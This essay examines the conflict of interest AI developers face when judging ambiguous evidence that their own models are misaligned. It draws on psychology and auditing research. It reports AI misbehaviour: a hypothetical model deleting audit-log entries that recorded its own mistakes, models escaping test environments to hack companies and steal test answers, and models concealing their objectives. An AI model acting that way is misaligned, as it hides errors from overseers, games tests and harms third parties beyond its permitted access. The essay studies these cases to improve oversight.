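# Conflict of interest when an AI developer judges evidence that its own model is misaligned

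## What the developer has to judge, and what it stands to gain

Misalignment is an AI model's tendency to act on aims or habits that its developer did not intend and would not approve. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, look for it both before and after they release a model. The results can often be read in more than one way, and the company that built the model usually decides which reading to accept. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the same companies evaluate their models' safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public learns about them. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in the US Congress that would license outside verifiers. How much a company's stake in the answer biases its judgment, and what reduces that bias, are empirical questions, and medicine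 and accounting have a much longer record on them than AI does.

### Three forms of evidence

Most evidence of misalignment comes from behavioural tests. Researchers invent a scenario, give the model a task and some tools (such as a mailbox or a code repository), run the scenario many times and count how often the model does something it should not. Anthropic published one such result about Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. When testers told it to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, it seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*.

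A second source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A researcher or another AI model reads it for signs of intent, such as a plan to hide something or a remark that the scenario looks staged. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI widened its monitoring of chains of thought during training and evaluation. The written reasoning may not show everything that drives the behaviour, so a model could be misaligned even if its chain of thought shows no sign of it.

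Interpretability, the third form, examines the model's internal computation rather than its words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Researchers record those numbers while the model handles, for example, a set of honest answers and a set of dishonest ones, and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then check for the pattern in a new case, or suppress it and rerun the test to see whether the behaviour changes. But someone still has to judge what the pattern represents. A pattern that researchers label "deception" might instead track fiction or role-play if the dishonest examples resembled those.

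### One finding, several readings

Suppose a developer tests a new model as a bookkeeping assistant and instructs it to delete faulty records and never to alter the audit log. In 6 of 50 runs, the model deletes log entries that recorded its own mistakes.

The model may be misaligned, having made errors and then hidden them. Or it may have treated the scenario as unreal. The imaginary firm has a silly name and a four-line log, and the model remarks on this in its chain of thought in two of the six runs. Or the task may be badly designed. An entry about a mistake is arguably a faulty record, in which case the two instructions conflict and the model had to break one.

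More evidence may not settle whether the model is misaligned. Suppose the interpretability team finds that a pattern it associates with recognising tests is present in all six runs where the model deleted the log, and also in the 44 where it didn't. The pattern therefore cannot explain the difference. The testers then reword the instructions so that they no longer conflict, run the scenario 50 more times, and see 2 deletions instead of 6. People inclined to blame the task will point to the drop, and people inclined to worry will point to the two remaining deletions. Even if the rewording made no difference, chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven. Several hundred more runs would reduce the doubt about whether the rewording helped, but they would not explain the remaining deletions. The finding is ambiguous, meaning that competent people can read it as a sign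 of misalignment or as something harmless, such as a flaw in the test.

The "unreal" reading is also less reassuring than it looks. Freedman and Hadfield recount how a contractor accidentally connected an Anthropic testing environment to the internet, and the models being tested then broke into three outside companies. Whether or not those models thought their environment was real, a model that breaks rules when it thinks a scenario is a game can do real damage the first time it mistakes a real situation for a game.

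### Two errors, and who pays for them

A developer facing such a finding can go wrong by releasing a misaligned model or by holding back a sound one.

A bad release damages the developer's reputation and leaves it with repairs to make, but much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of this harm, although they happened during testing. Freedman and Hadfield describe how a combination of OpenAI models, one of them already public, escaped a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. In the Anthropic case, the models stole data from one of the three companies and planted malware at another.

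A developer that holds back a sound model immediately loses sales and ground to rivals, and its expensive work stalls. Kahn reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. Customers lose as well. When the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, people in Britain feared that even short delays could hurt productivity and leave companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. A rule of holding a model back whenever there is doubt would therefore have drawbacks for the public as well as the developer.

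The way these costs divide matters even if everybody reads the evidence perfectly. Let *D* be the cost of holding back a sound model, *H* the harm from releasing a misaligned one, and *s* the share of that harm that lands on the developer. A developer that bears all of *D* and looks only at its own losses will release the model as long as the chance of misalignment is below

*D* / (*D* + *sH*).

In an invented example where *H* is 99 times as large as *D*, a developer that bore all the harm (*s* = 1) would hold the model back once the chance of misalignment passed 1%. If it bore only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would rise to about 9%. When the estimated chance is between those two figures, the public would want the model held back and the developer would not. Any bias in the developer's estimate would be an additional problem.

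### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes primary from secondary interests. A primary interest is what a professional's judgment is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else that may influence that judgment, such as financial gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). When an AI developer reads a test result, the primary interest is a correct reading, for the sake of everyone the model could affect. Revenue, the launch date and loyalty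 to colleagues are secondary interests.

Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, states that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. A researcher who holds shares whose price depends on a result has a conflict even if she would never distort that result. Most secondary interests, such as wanting a company to prosper, are legitimate within limits. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and the National Academies do not assume that it corrupts people more.

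People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their motives or by the quality of their decisions. The National Academies answer that outsiders can seldom establish motives, which are spread over many small judgments, and that a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Most people affected by the decisions cannot assess them, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with plausible reasons on each side, as in the bookkeeping case. The developer will have respectable arguments for whichever reading it picks, and an outsider who sees only those arguments cannot tell whether the developer's stake in the outcome influenced the choice.

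An executive might object that serving shareholders is also a duty. That would make this what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, a clash between two claims that can both count as primary. The objection has some force when the developer is deciding whether to release the model, because it can properly weigh the cost of delay. But the objection doesn't apply to interpreting a test result, since the share price has no bearing on why the model deleted the log entries.

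### The stakes in late 2026

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue was near $17 billion, and Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that growth is the main question for some investors. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

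OpenAI plans to follow in 2027, and it is under more strain. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below target. On December 3 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's guiding measure would now be "time-discounted revenue". Such a measure counts a dollar earned next year as less than a dollar earned now, so delaying a launch lowers the result even if every customer waits.

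A stock market listing also exposes a developer to the judgment of analysts. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot first, analysts could mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe, even when the company believes it made the right call. Anthropic has some protection because a special share structure keeps power with its seven founders, but this leaves the decision more in the hands of people who own a great deal of the company.

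Staff also own a great deal of Anthropic. At the end of September, its roughly 5,300 employees held around 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards, worth close to $250 billion at the offer price of $83, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Other reports give similar figures. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee above $40 million. Holdings vary widely. Estimates of the number of early hires with $100 million or more range from 400 to 600, and each founder's stake exceeds $20 billion.

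How much these fortunes change with the share price probably matters more to a judgment about a model than their size does. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. A 10% fall from that price would take about $28 billion off the staff's holdings, or some $5 million per employee on average. Employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reports, so most of the wealth stayed tied to the price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which cuts what they personally stand to gain, though a higher price still means more to give. The published estimates do not separate the people who test models from the people who sell them, so it is unclear how much an alignment researcher typically has at stake.

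Launch schedules also limit the time a developer has to judge the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was among Anthropic's latest models in early 2026. Fable 5 was out by June, and by mid-August researchers were publishing scores for Claude Opus 5. At that pace a new model arrives every two to four months, and a two-week pause, like the one OpenAI took in its training, would take up an eighth to a quarter of that time. In his memo, Brockman asks OpenAI's staff to plan projects around six months where they might have planned for two years. Developers have to run tests and read the results within such intervals, and the reading takes longer than the testing. Anthropic did not notice its three break-ins for months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records.

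Loyalty is the hardest of these interests to quantify. The National Academies count recognition for personal achievement and favours to colleagues among secondary interests, and both are present when people assess a model that they or their friends spent months building. It is also hard to hire someone with no ties to the team, because most experts in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones, work at the companies that make them, as Freedman and Hadfield observe. But loyalty can also lead people to favour the harsher reading of the evidence. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could suffer and people could leave if they feel the company is not living up to it. Nolan lists this among the risk factors, alongside the ordinary commercial ones.

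Some critics think AI developers also have a financial motive to raise alarm. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily meet. In Kahn's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company tries to propose rules that burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Even if Sacks is right, the gain would come from public worry about AI in general, and it is hard to see how a developer would profit from a finding that keeps its own newest model off the market while a rival's is on sale. Axios paraphrases Amodei as saying that AI companies lack the incentive to be honest about the technology's risks, given the money and power at stake. He has one of the largest such stakes himself, which makes the remark harder to dismiss as a critic's suspicion.

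A researcher at the developer is usually the first to see the finding and takes it to colleagues, who argue over it and try variations of the test. The team writes up the result in an alignment assessment, a study of how the model tends to behave and why. Much of the assessment goes into the system card, the report that the developer publishes with the model. Executives then decide what the finding means and whether the company may use or release the model, under rules that the company largely wrote itself.

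## How an interest can change the reading of the same evidence

A developer's executives can see the same test results as an outsider, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach a different conclusion about what a finding means and whether to release the model. Their interest in the outcome can change how much weight they give the finding, how much risk they accept before acting, or which analyses they rely on. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

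### The weight given to a finding

Suppose that 5% of new models are misaligned, and that a test like the bookkeeping one produces a worrying finding with 60% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 would be misaligned, and 30 of these would show the finding. For harmless reasons, 95 of the 950 sound models would also show it. A model that shows the finding therefore has a 24% chance of being misaligned (30 out of 125).

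The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance of misalignment before the test, and *a* and *b* are the chances of the finding in a misaligned and a sound model, the chance afterwards is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

People have the most room to disagree about *b*, since no one can look up how often a sound model deletes log entries because its instructions conflict or the scenario looks fake. They have to estimate it. A reader who thinks these harmless deletions are twice as likely will put *b* at 20%. Then 190 sound models would delete entries, and the chance of misalignment falls to 30 in 220, or about 14%.

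A higher estimate of *b* isn't in itself a sign of bias. The people who wrote the test may know that its instructions confuse every model, in which case 20% could be the better figure. But an interest in releasing the model can also raise the estimate, and the written result would look the same.

### The bar for acting

Deciding whether to release a model takes both an estimate of the risk that it is misaligned and a judgment about how much risk is too much. Suppose releasing a misaligned model causes a loss of 4 and needlessly delaying a sound one causes a loss of 1. The earlier formula, *D* / (*D* + *sH*), then sets the threshold for holding a model back at 20%, so an estimate of 24% means holding the model back.

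If the company counts only half of the harm (*s* = 0.5), the bar rises to 33%. At 24%, the model goes out.

Either shift alone therefore reverses the decision. A reader whose estimate is 14% releases the model under a 20% bar, and a company with a 33% bar releases it even when the estimate is 24%. Much smaller shifts would also reverse the decision. Raising *b* from 10% to 13% lowers the estimate from 24% to just under 20%, and ignoring a quarter of the harm raises the bar from 20% to 25%. An outsider who hears only that the company found the risk acceptable cannot tell whether it gave the finding little weight or set a high bar.

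The two shifts also compound. If a second, unrelated test turns up another worrying finding, with the same rates as before, the original reader's estimate rises to about 65%. A reader who puts *b* at 20% both times reaches only 32%, and a company that sets its bar at 33% would still release the model.

### The choice among analyses

A team can usually analyse a result in several reasonable ways. In the bookkeeping case, it could count every run, or drop those in which the model remarked that the scenario looked fake. It could also compare the deletions with those of the previous model, reword the instructions and start again, or have another AI model grade the chain of thought for signs that the model intended to hide something. Suppose each of these five analyses has a 30% chance of clearing a misaligned model, independently of the others. The chance that none of them clears it is 0.7 to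 the fifth power, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one does is about 83%.

How reassuring a favourable analysis is depends on how the team chose it. In this example, a sound model passes each analysis 90% of the time, and the initial estimate of the chance of misalignment is 24%. If the team chose one analysis beforehand and the model passed, that chance drops to about 10%. If the team ran all five and reported one that the model passed, the estimate should fall only to about 21%, because nearly every model passes at least one. A decision-maker who doesn't know about the other four will use the 10% figure and release a model that should have been held back under the 20% bar. If the model failed those four, the chance of misalignment is above 99%.

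Real analyses of the same 50 runs overlap, so five of them give fewer than five independent chances, and the 83% is too high. But a team can also try more than five. This selection can happen without anyone planning it, if people stop when a result looks right to them and keep checking when it looks wrong.

### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for weighing evidence in good faith but in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. According to Ziva Kunda's classic review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have come up with different ones if they had wanted the opposite. This gives them an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from earlier researchers.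 But if they can't find a respectable justification, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

In one of Kunda's experiments, women and men read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. Since heavy consumers of both sexes presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand, this suggests that the women were less convinced because they had something to lose. In a later experiment, readers threatened by the evidence rated a study's methods as less sound than other readers did, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones. People at a developer would probably respond similarly, accepting overwhelming evidence against their model but underrating moderate evidence.

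Ambiguous evidence may become more common. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Weaker measurements would make it easier to argue reasonably for either conclusion about whether a model is misaligned.

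Kunda's review contains less evidence on how people choose among analyses. The nearest experiment uses a puzzle in which a witness says that a green cab caused an accident. People usually ignore how common green cabs are. Participants asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use that figure, which helped their client when green cabs were rare. Kunda concedes that they may simply have thought harder and happened to find a useful rule.

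The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Almost any claim has some support and almost any evidence has a flaw, so people tend to accept the welcome claim and reject the unwelcome one. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this idea on 44 students in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). They used a questionnaire to sort the students into people with strong, changeable emotions and people with steady ones. Each student then had to test the claim that everyone of one type in a certain study had died early, by choosing which two of four cards to turn over. The correct choice includes the card for a person who died late, which most people overlook even though it could prove the claim false. Of the students whose own type was said to die early, 46% chose correctly,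 compared with 10% of the others.

The sample is small, but the students with a reason to resist the claim reasoned better. Asking "Must I believe this?" is good practice, and the harm comes from asking it only about bad news. If a developer's team can think of a reason to blame a confusing instruction, it should also ask what evidence would disprove that explanation, and look for it.

### Unintended bias and concealment

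After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the main problem in auditing is unconscious bias, not fraud. Bookkeeping leaves much to judgment, and accounting firms are close to their clients, so even honest and meticulous auditors can unintentionally distort the numbers. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this process "moral seduction" and argued that professionals are often unaware of how far it has gone.

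Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest influences people quickly and without effort, while professional duty usually takes deliberate thought, which is harder for people who are busy or distracted. Who would suffer also matters, because an auditor knows which managers and employees a bad report will hurt, but the investors it would protect are a large, anonymous group. An alignment team close to a launch is in much the same position. It has little time, knows the colleagues whose work a finding of misalignment would delay, and will probably never meet the people a misaligned model might harm.

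Moore and Loewenstein don't claim this happens to everyone, and their paper reviews other people's experiments without adding a new one. They also hope training can make professional values as automatic as self-interest. A company whose staff joined for its safety mission may already have some of that protection, but it would be unwise to rely on it. In Harvard Magazine's *Excerpt from "Blind Spot"* (2011), Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe how good people harm others in ways that contradict their own conscious beliefs.

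In concealment, by contrast, someone believes that the model is misaligned and hides it, for example by destroying transcripts or leaving the finding out of the system card. The remedies are the usual ones against fraud: inspectors with access to the original records, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties. These do little about an honest but biased reading, because an inspector will find every transcript in place with a reasonable argument beside it, and the employee who wrote the argument hasn't hidden anything.

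Penalties work poorly against unintended bias because people cannot refrain from something they don't notice themselves doing. Moore and Loewenstein add that violations are hard to detect, and that a distant, uncertain punishment influences people less than an immediate reward. A fine can even backfire. When one day-care centre began fining parents who collected their children late, more of them came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy.

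Moore and Loewenstein would therefore start by removing the conflict where possible. In Martin's summary of the 2002 article, the proposals for auditing include fixed contracts during which the client cannot dismiss the auditor, a ban on rehiring the same firm afterwards, and a five-year wait before an auditor may take a job with a client. An AI developer's equivalent would be to have people whose pay and careers do not depend on the launch judge the evidence. A team can also help limit bias by choosing its main analysis and decision threshold before it sees any results, and by having someone judge the transcripts without knowing which answer the company would prefer.

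In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others showed less of several common biases, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. Most of those people had no preferred answer, so a developer's staff might benefit less. Still, a promise of outside review will probably do more good if it is made before a test than after it.

Unintended bias can also turn into concealment. Moore and Loewenstein quote an audit professional who told US regulators how companies end up committing fraud without setting out to. Under pressure, a company makes a few small adjustments that seem harmless, then has to build on them each quarter. A developer that has blamed one finding on a faulty test is in a similar position when the next finding arrives, because taking the new finding seriously would mean admitting that its first judgment may have been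 wrong.

### Reputation and liability

Missing a real problem can seriously harm a developer, which gives it a reason to be careful. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats misbehaving models as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and a loss of business customers' trust. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic itself warned investors its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents and damage its reputation.

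These costs mainly affect the bar for acting. In the worked example, a developer with an estimate of 24% holds the model back only if it expects to bear about four-fifths of the harm. That is plausible if the failure is discovered quickly, can be traced to one model, and causes damage the company can afford to pay for. If a bookkeeping assistant destroys a client's records, the developer might even lose more in sales than the client loses from the missing data, which would make the developer more cautious than the public needs.

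A developer is much less likely to bear all the losses from a catastrophe than from a smaller failure. A company can lose no more than it owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Damage to reputation also spreads to the developer's rivals. Ortutay reports that Anthropic counts a serious incident involving any frontier AI among the risks to its own business.

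The law could close some of the gap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. A board that took this duty literally would count all of the harm and return the threshold to 20%, but the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get.

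Liability does less to prevent bias in how much weight a developer gives a finding. Higher stakes make people think harder, as Kunda shows, but they can still favour one side. An executive who sincerely believes a bad instruction caused the log deletions doesn't expect a lawsuit, so liability won't change how they read the evidence.

### Alarm as marketing

Sacks suspects Anthropic of raising alarm to win favourable regulation. Other critics think that alarm helps to sell the technology. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling the world that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

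When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI truly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. Buyers may conclude that software able to end civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as email.

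The case of Anthropic's Mythos model gives this argument some support. In April 2026 the company announced that the model was too dangerous for general release, and it let selected partners use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. An unnamed industry figure with access to the project told the Washington Examiner, in *Security expert* (2026), that Anthropic had exaggerated and was using its restraint to win trust. Anthropic pointed out that it and about 50 partners had identified more than 10,000 of the most serious vulnerabilities, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 issues in Firefox, over ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model. So a developer can gain publicity by holding back a model, but it can also lose control of the consequences, as Anthropic did when the June restrictions on foreign access followed.

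In that case, Anthropic advertised a capability. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is valuable to anyone who controls it, and its danger is evidence of its power. Misalignment is harder to sell, because a bookkeeping assistant that hides its mistakes is a worse bookkeeping assistant. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that journalists at the technology news site TechCrunch disagreed about how to interpret the recent incidents. Kirsten Korosec thought that accounts of models breaking their limits could amount to showing off, and that investors might pay more for a dangerous model. Sean O'Kane thought that episodes such as the attack on Hugging Face looked more like companies losing control of their models than like publicity.

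Anthropic's prospectus is an obvious place to look for alarm aimed at investors, but readers disagree about how alarming it is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down considerably and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the disclosures are weak evidence of a sales pitch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could provoke a political backlash or disproportionate regulation.

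A developer's preference for dramatic findings would offset its bias towards release only if it affected the developer's judgment of the model it is about to sell. That might happen when the finding makes the model look powerful and a limited release can still earn money. Otherwise, a developer can warn about the dangers of AI and still judge its next product safe enough.

### Researchers who hope to find a problem

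Safety researchers have interests of their own. Moore and Loewenstein observe that academics earn large professional rewards for excellent results, and that no one will ever catch all those who take liberties with their findings. In alignment research, an excellent result is often an alarming one. Evidence that a famous model deceives its users gets more attention than evidence that it behaved well, and it strengthens the case for hiring more people to do this research. Strong beliefs can bias a researcher's reading of evidence just as ambition can. Coxon gave up his job over his beliefs, which is good evidence that he was sincere but little evidence of how he would read an ambiguous transcript.

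In principle, this bias could cancel the executives' bias. A researcher who thinks the harmless explanation is half as likely to produce the finding as it really is would put *b* at 5% and get a 39% chance of misalignment, compared with the executive's 14%. A neutral person who gave the two estimates equal weight would arrive at about 26%, close to the correct 24%. This works only if the two biases are about the same size and someone without a stake makes the decision. If the executive makes it, the researcher's alarm may instead strengthen the executive's bias, because an executive who expects exaggeration will also discount accurate warnings.

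Sometimes the executive will be right to discount the researcher's results. Suppose the researcher ran five independent analyses, each of which flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones, and reported only one that raised a flag. At least one of the five would flag a sound model 41% of the time and a misaligned model 99% of the time. The correct estimate is then about 11%, so the executive's 14% was slightly too high. Neither can show which estimate is right without a record of every analysis the researcher ran.

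## Experiments that give people a stake and the same file

A developer and an outside critic who disagree about a finding usually differ in more than their interests. They may have different training, or one may have seen evidence that the other hasn't. Experimenters can remove these differences by giving everyone the same documents and assigning sides at random. If the two sides then disagree by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the disagreement.

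### Learning one's side before or after reading

In Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues' *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the procedure. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew this. They guessed what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Then they had half an hour to agree. The driver started with $10 and gave the motorcyclist $1 for every $10,000 in the settlement. Both paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, they had to accept the judge's actual award of $30,560 and pay further fees.

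The researchers varied only when the pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver. Some pairs learned this before they read the testimony, and others after they had read it and made their guesses. When they negotiated, all the pairs had the same money at stake and the same reasons to bluff. Yet 28% of the pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The difference must have arisen during the reading. The researchers expected this because people can easily interpret facts in their own favor as they read them, but find it harder to change an honest estimate they have already made.

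The original gap of 22 percentage points probably overstates the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. They found that participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour, and that this accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role early. That supports the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

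The order in which advisers receive information also seems to affect their advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen had advisers recommend one of two options to a client and paid them a commission on one of them. Advisers who heard about the commission before they judged the options gave more biased advice than those who heard about it afterwards. *Mis-Nudging Morality* cites this work, along with a 2021 study by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, as evidence that changing the order of information can reduce self-serving behaviour. An adviser who has already decided that the other option is better can still recommend the one that pays, but has to do so knowingly, and penalties can deter that.

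Asking people to list the weak points of their own case may also help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) repeated the lawsuit experiment, but told some participants that people in disputes often overlook such weaknesses, then had them list their own. Autor reports much less bias in this group. A developer could ask a team that blames a worrying result on the test to list the weak points of that explanation, which would take little effort. Someone outside the team should read the list, because the team could easily fill it with minor points.

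*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own, and Babcock and Loewenstein see a self-serving bias in the answers. Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been bargaining tactics. Still, an AI developer makes a similar choice of comparison when it decides which earlier model to compare a new one with.

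### Private judgments with a reward for accuracy

Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate, so a slanted figure may be a bluff. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested what people believed when they had no reason to bluff. They recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and divided them into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients never saw. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as they could. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

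On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, or somewhat larger than the typical spread among agents on the same side, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

The method of payment made no detectable difference to these private figures. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. The agents on a flat fee favoured their side in private even though they had nothing to gain from it. With only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. But it suggests that paying safety staff a fixed salary, with no shares, would not by itself make them neutral.

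Moore and colleagues then tested whether a closer relationship makes the bias worse, with another 112 people and a flat fee for every agent. Some agents never met their client, some sat next to the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The two sides again disagreed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million and the other agents by $3.5 million, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

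A few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for months of building a model together. Hastorf and Cantril's *They Saw a Game* (1954), which Moore and colleagues cite, used real loyalties. Students at Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football match between their universities, and the Princeton students counted more than twice as many Dartmouth infractions as the Dartmouth students did. However, the two groups weren't randomly assigned, and they may have heard different accounts of the match beforehand.

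Earlier commitments may matter as much as friendship. All the agents had openly advised their clients before giving their private valuations, and some may have wanted to stay consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that people routinely bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public. Either explanation is a problem for a developer. If an engineer has told a launch meeting that the bookkeeping assistant deleted its log because of a confusing instruction, that engineer is no longer a good person to ask for a fresh opinion.

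The agents also underestimated their bias. In the experiment on payment, they recognized that their role had some influence, rating it 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by only $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Their valuations were about $3 million to $4 million away from the professors' figure. In the experiment on relationships, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and 25% were right. People who sincerely promise to correct for their own interest will probably correct too little.

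Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm (nine later withdrew) five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gap among the agents. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

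The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company that had hired them, but this result is hard to interpret because the published statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.081, which is not significant, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. The experiment also had no neutral group. Auditors advising an investor may lean towards caution, so the eight-point gap shows that the client matters but not which group was closer to the truth.

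### Forensic experts scoring the same offenders

An alignment researcher who reads an ambiguous transcript applies professional standards for an employer who would prefer one answer. The closest match among these experiments is *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013), in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same case files, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

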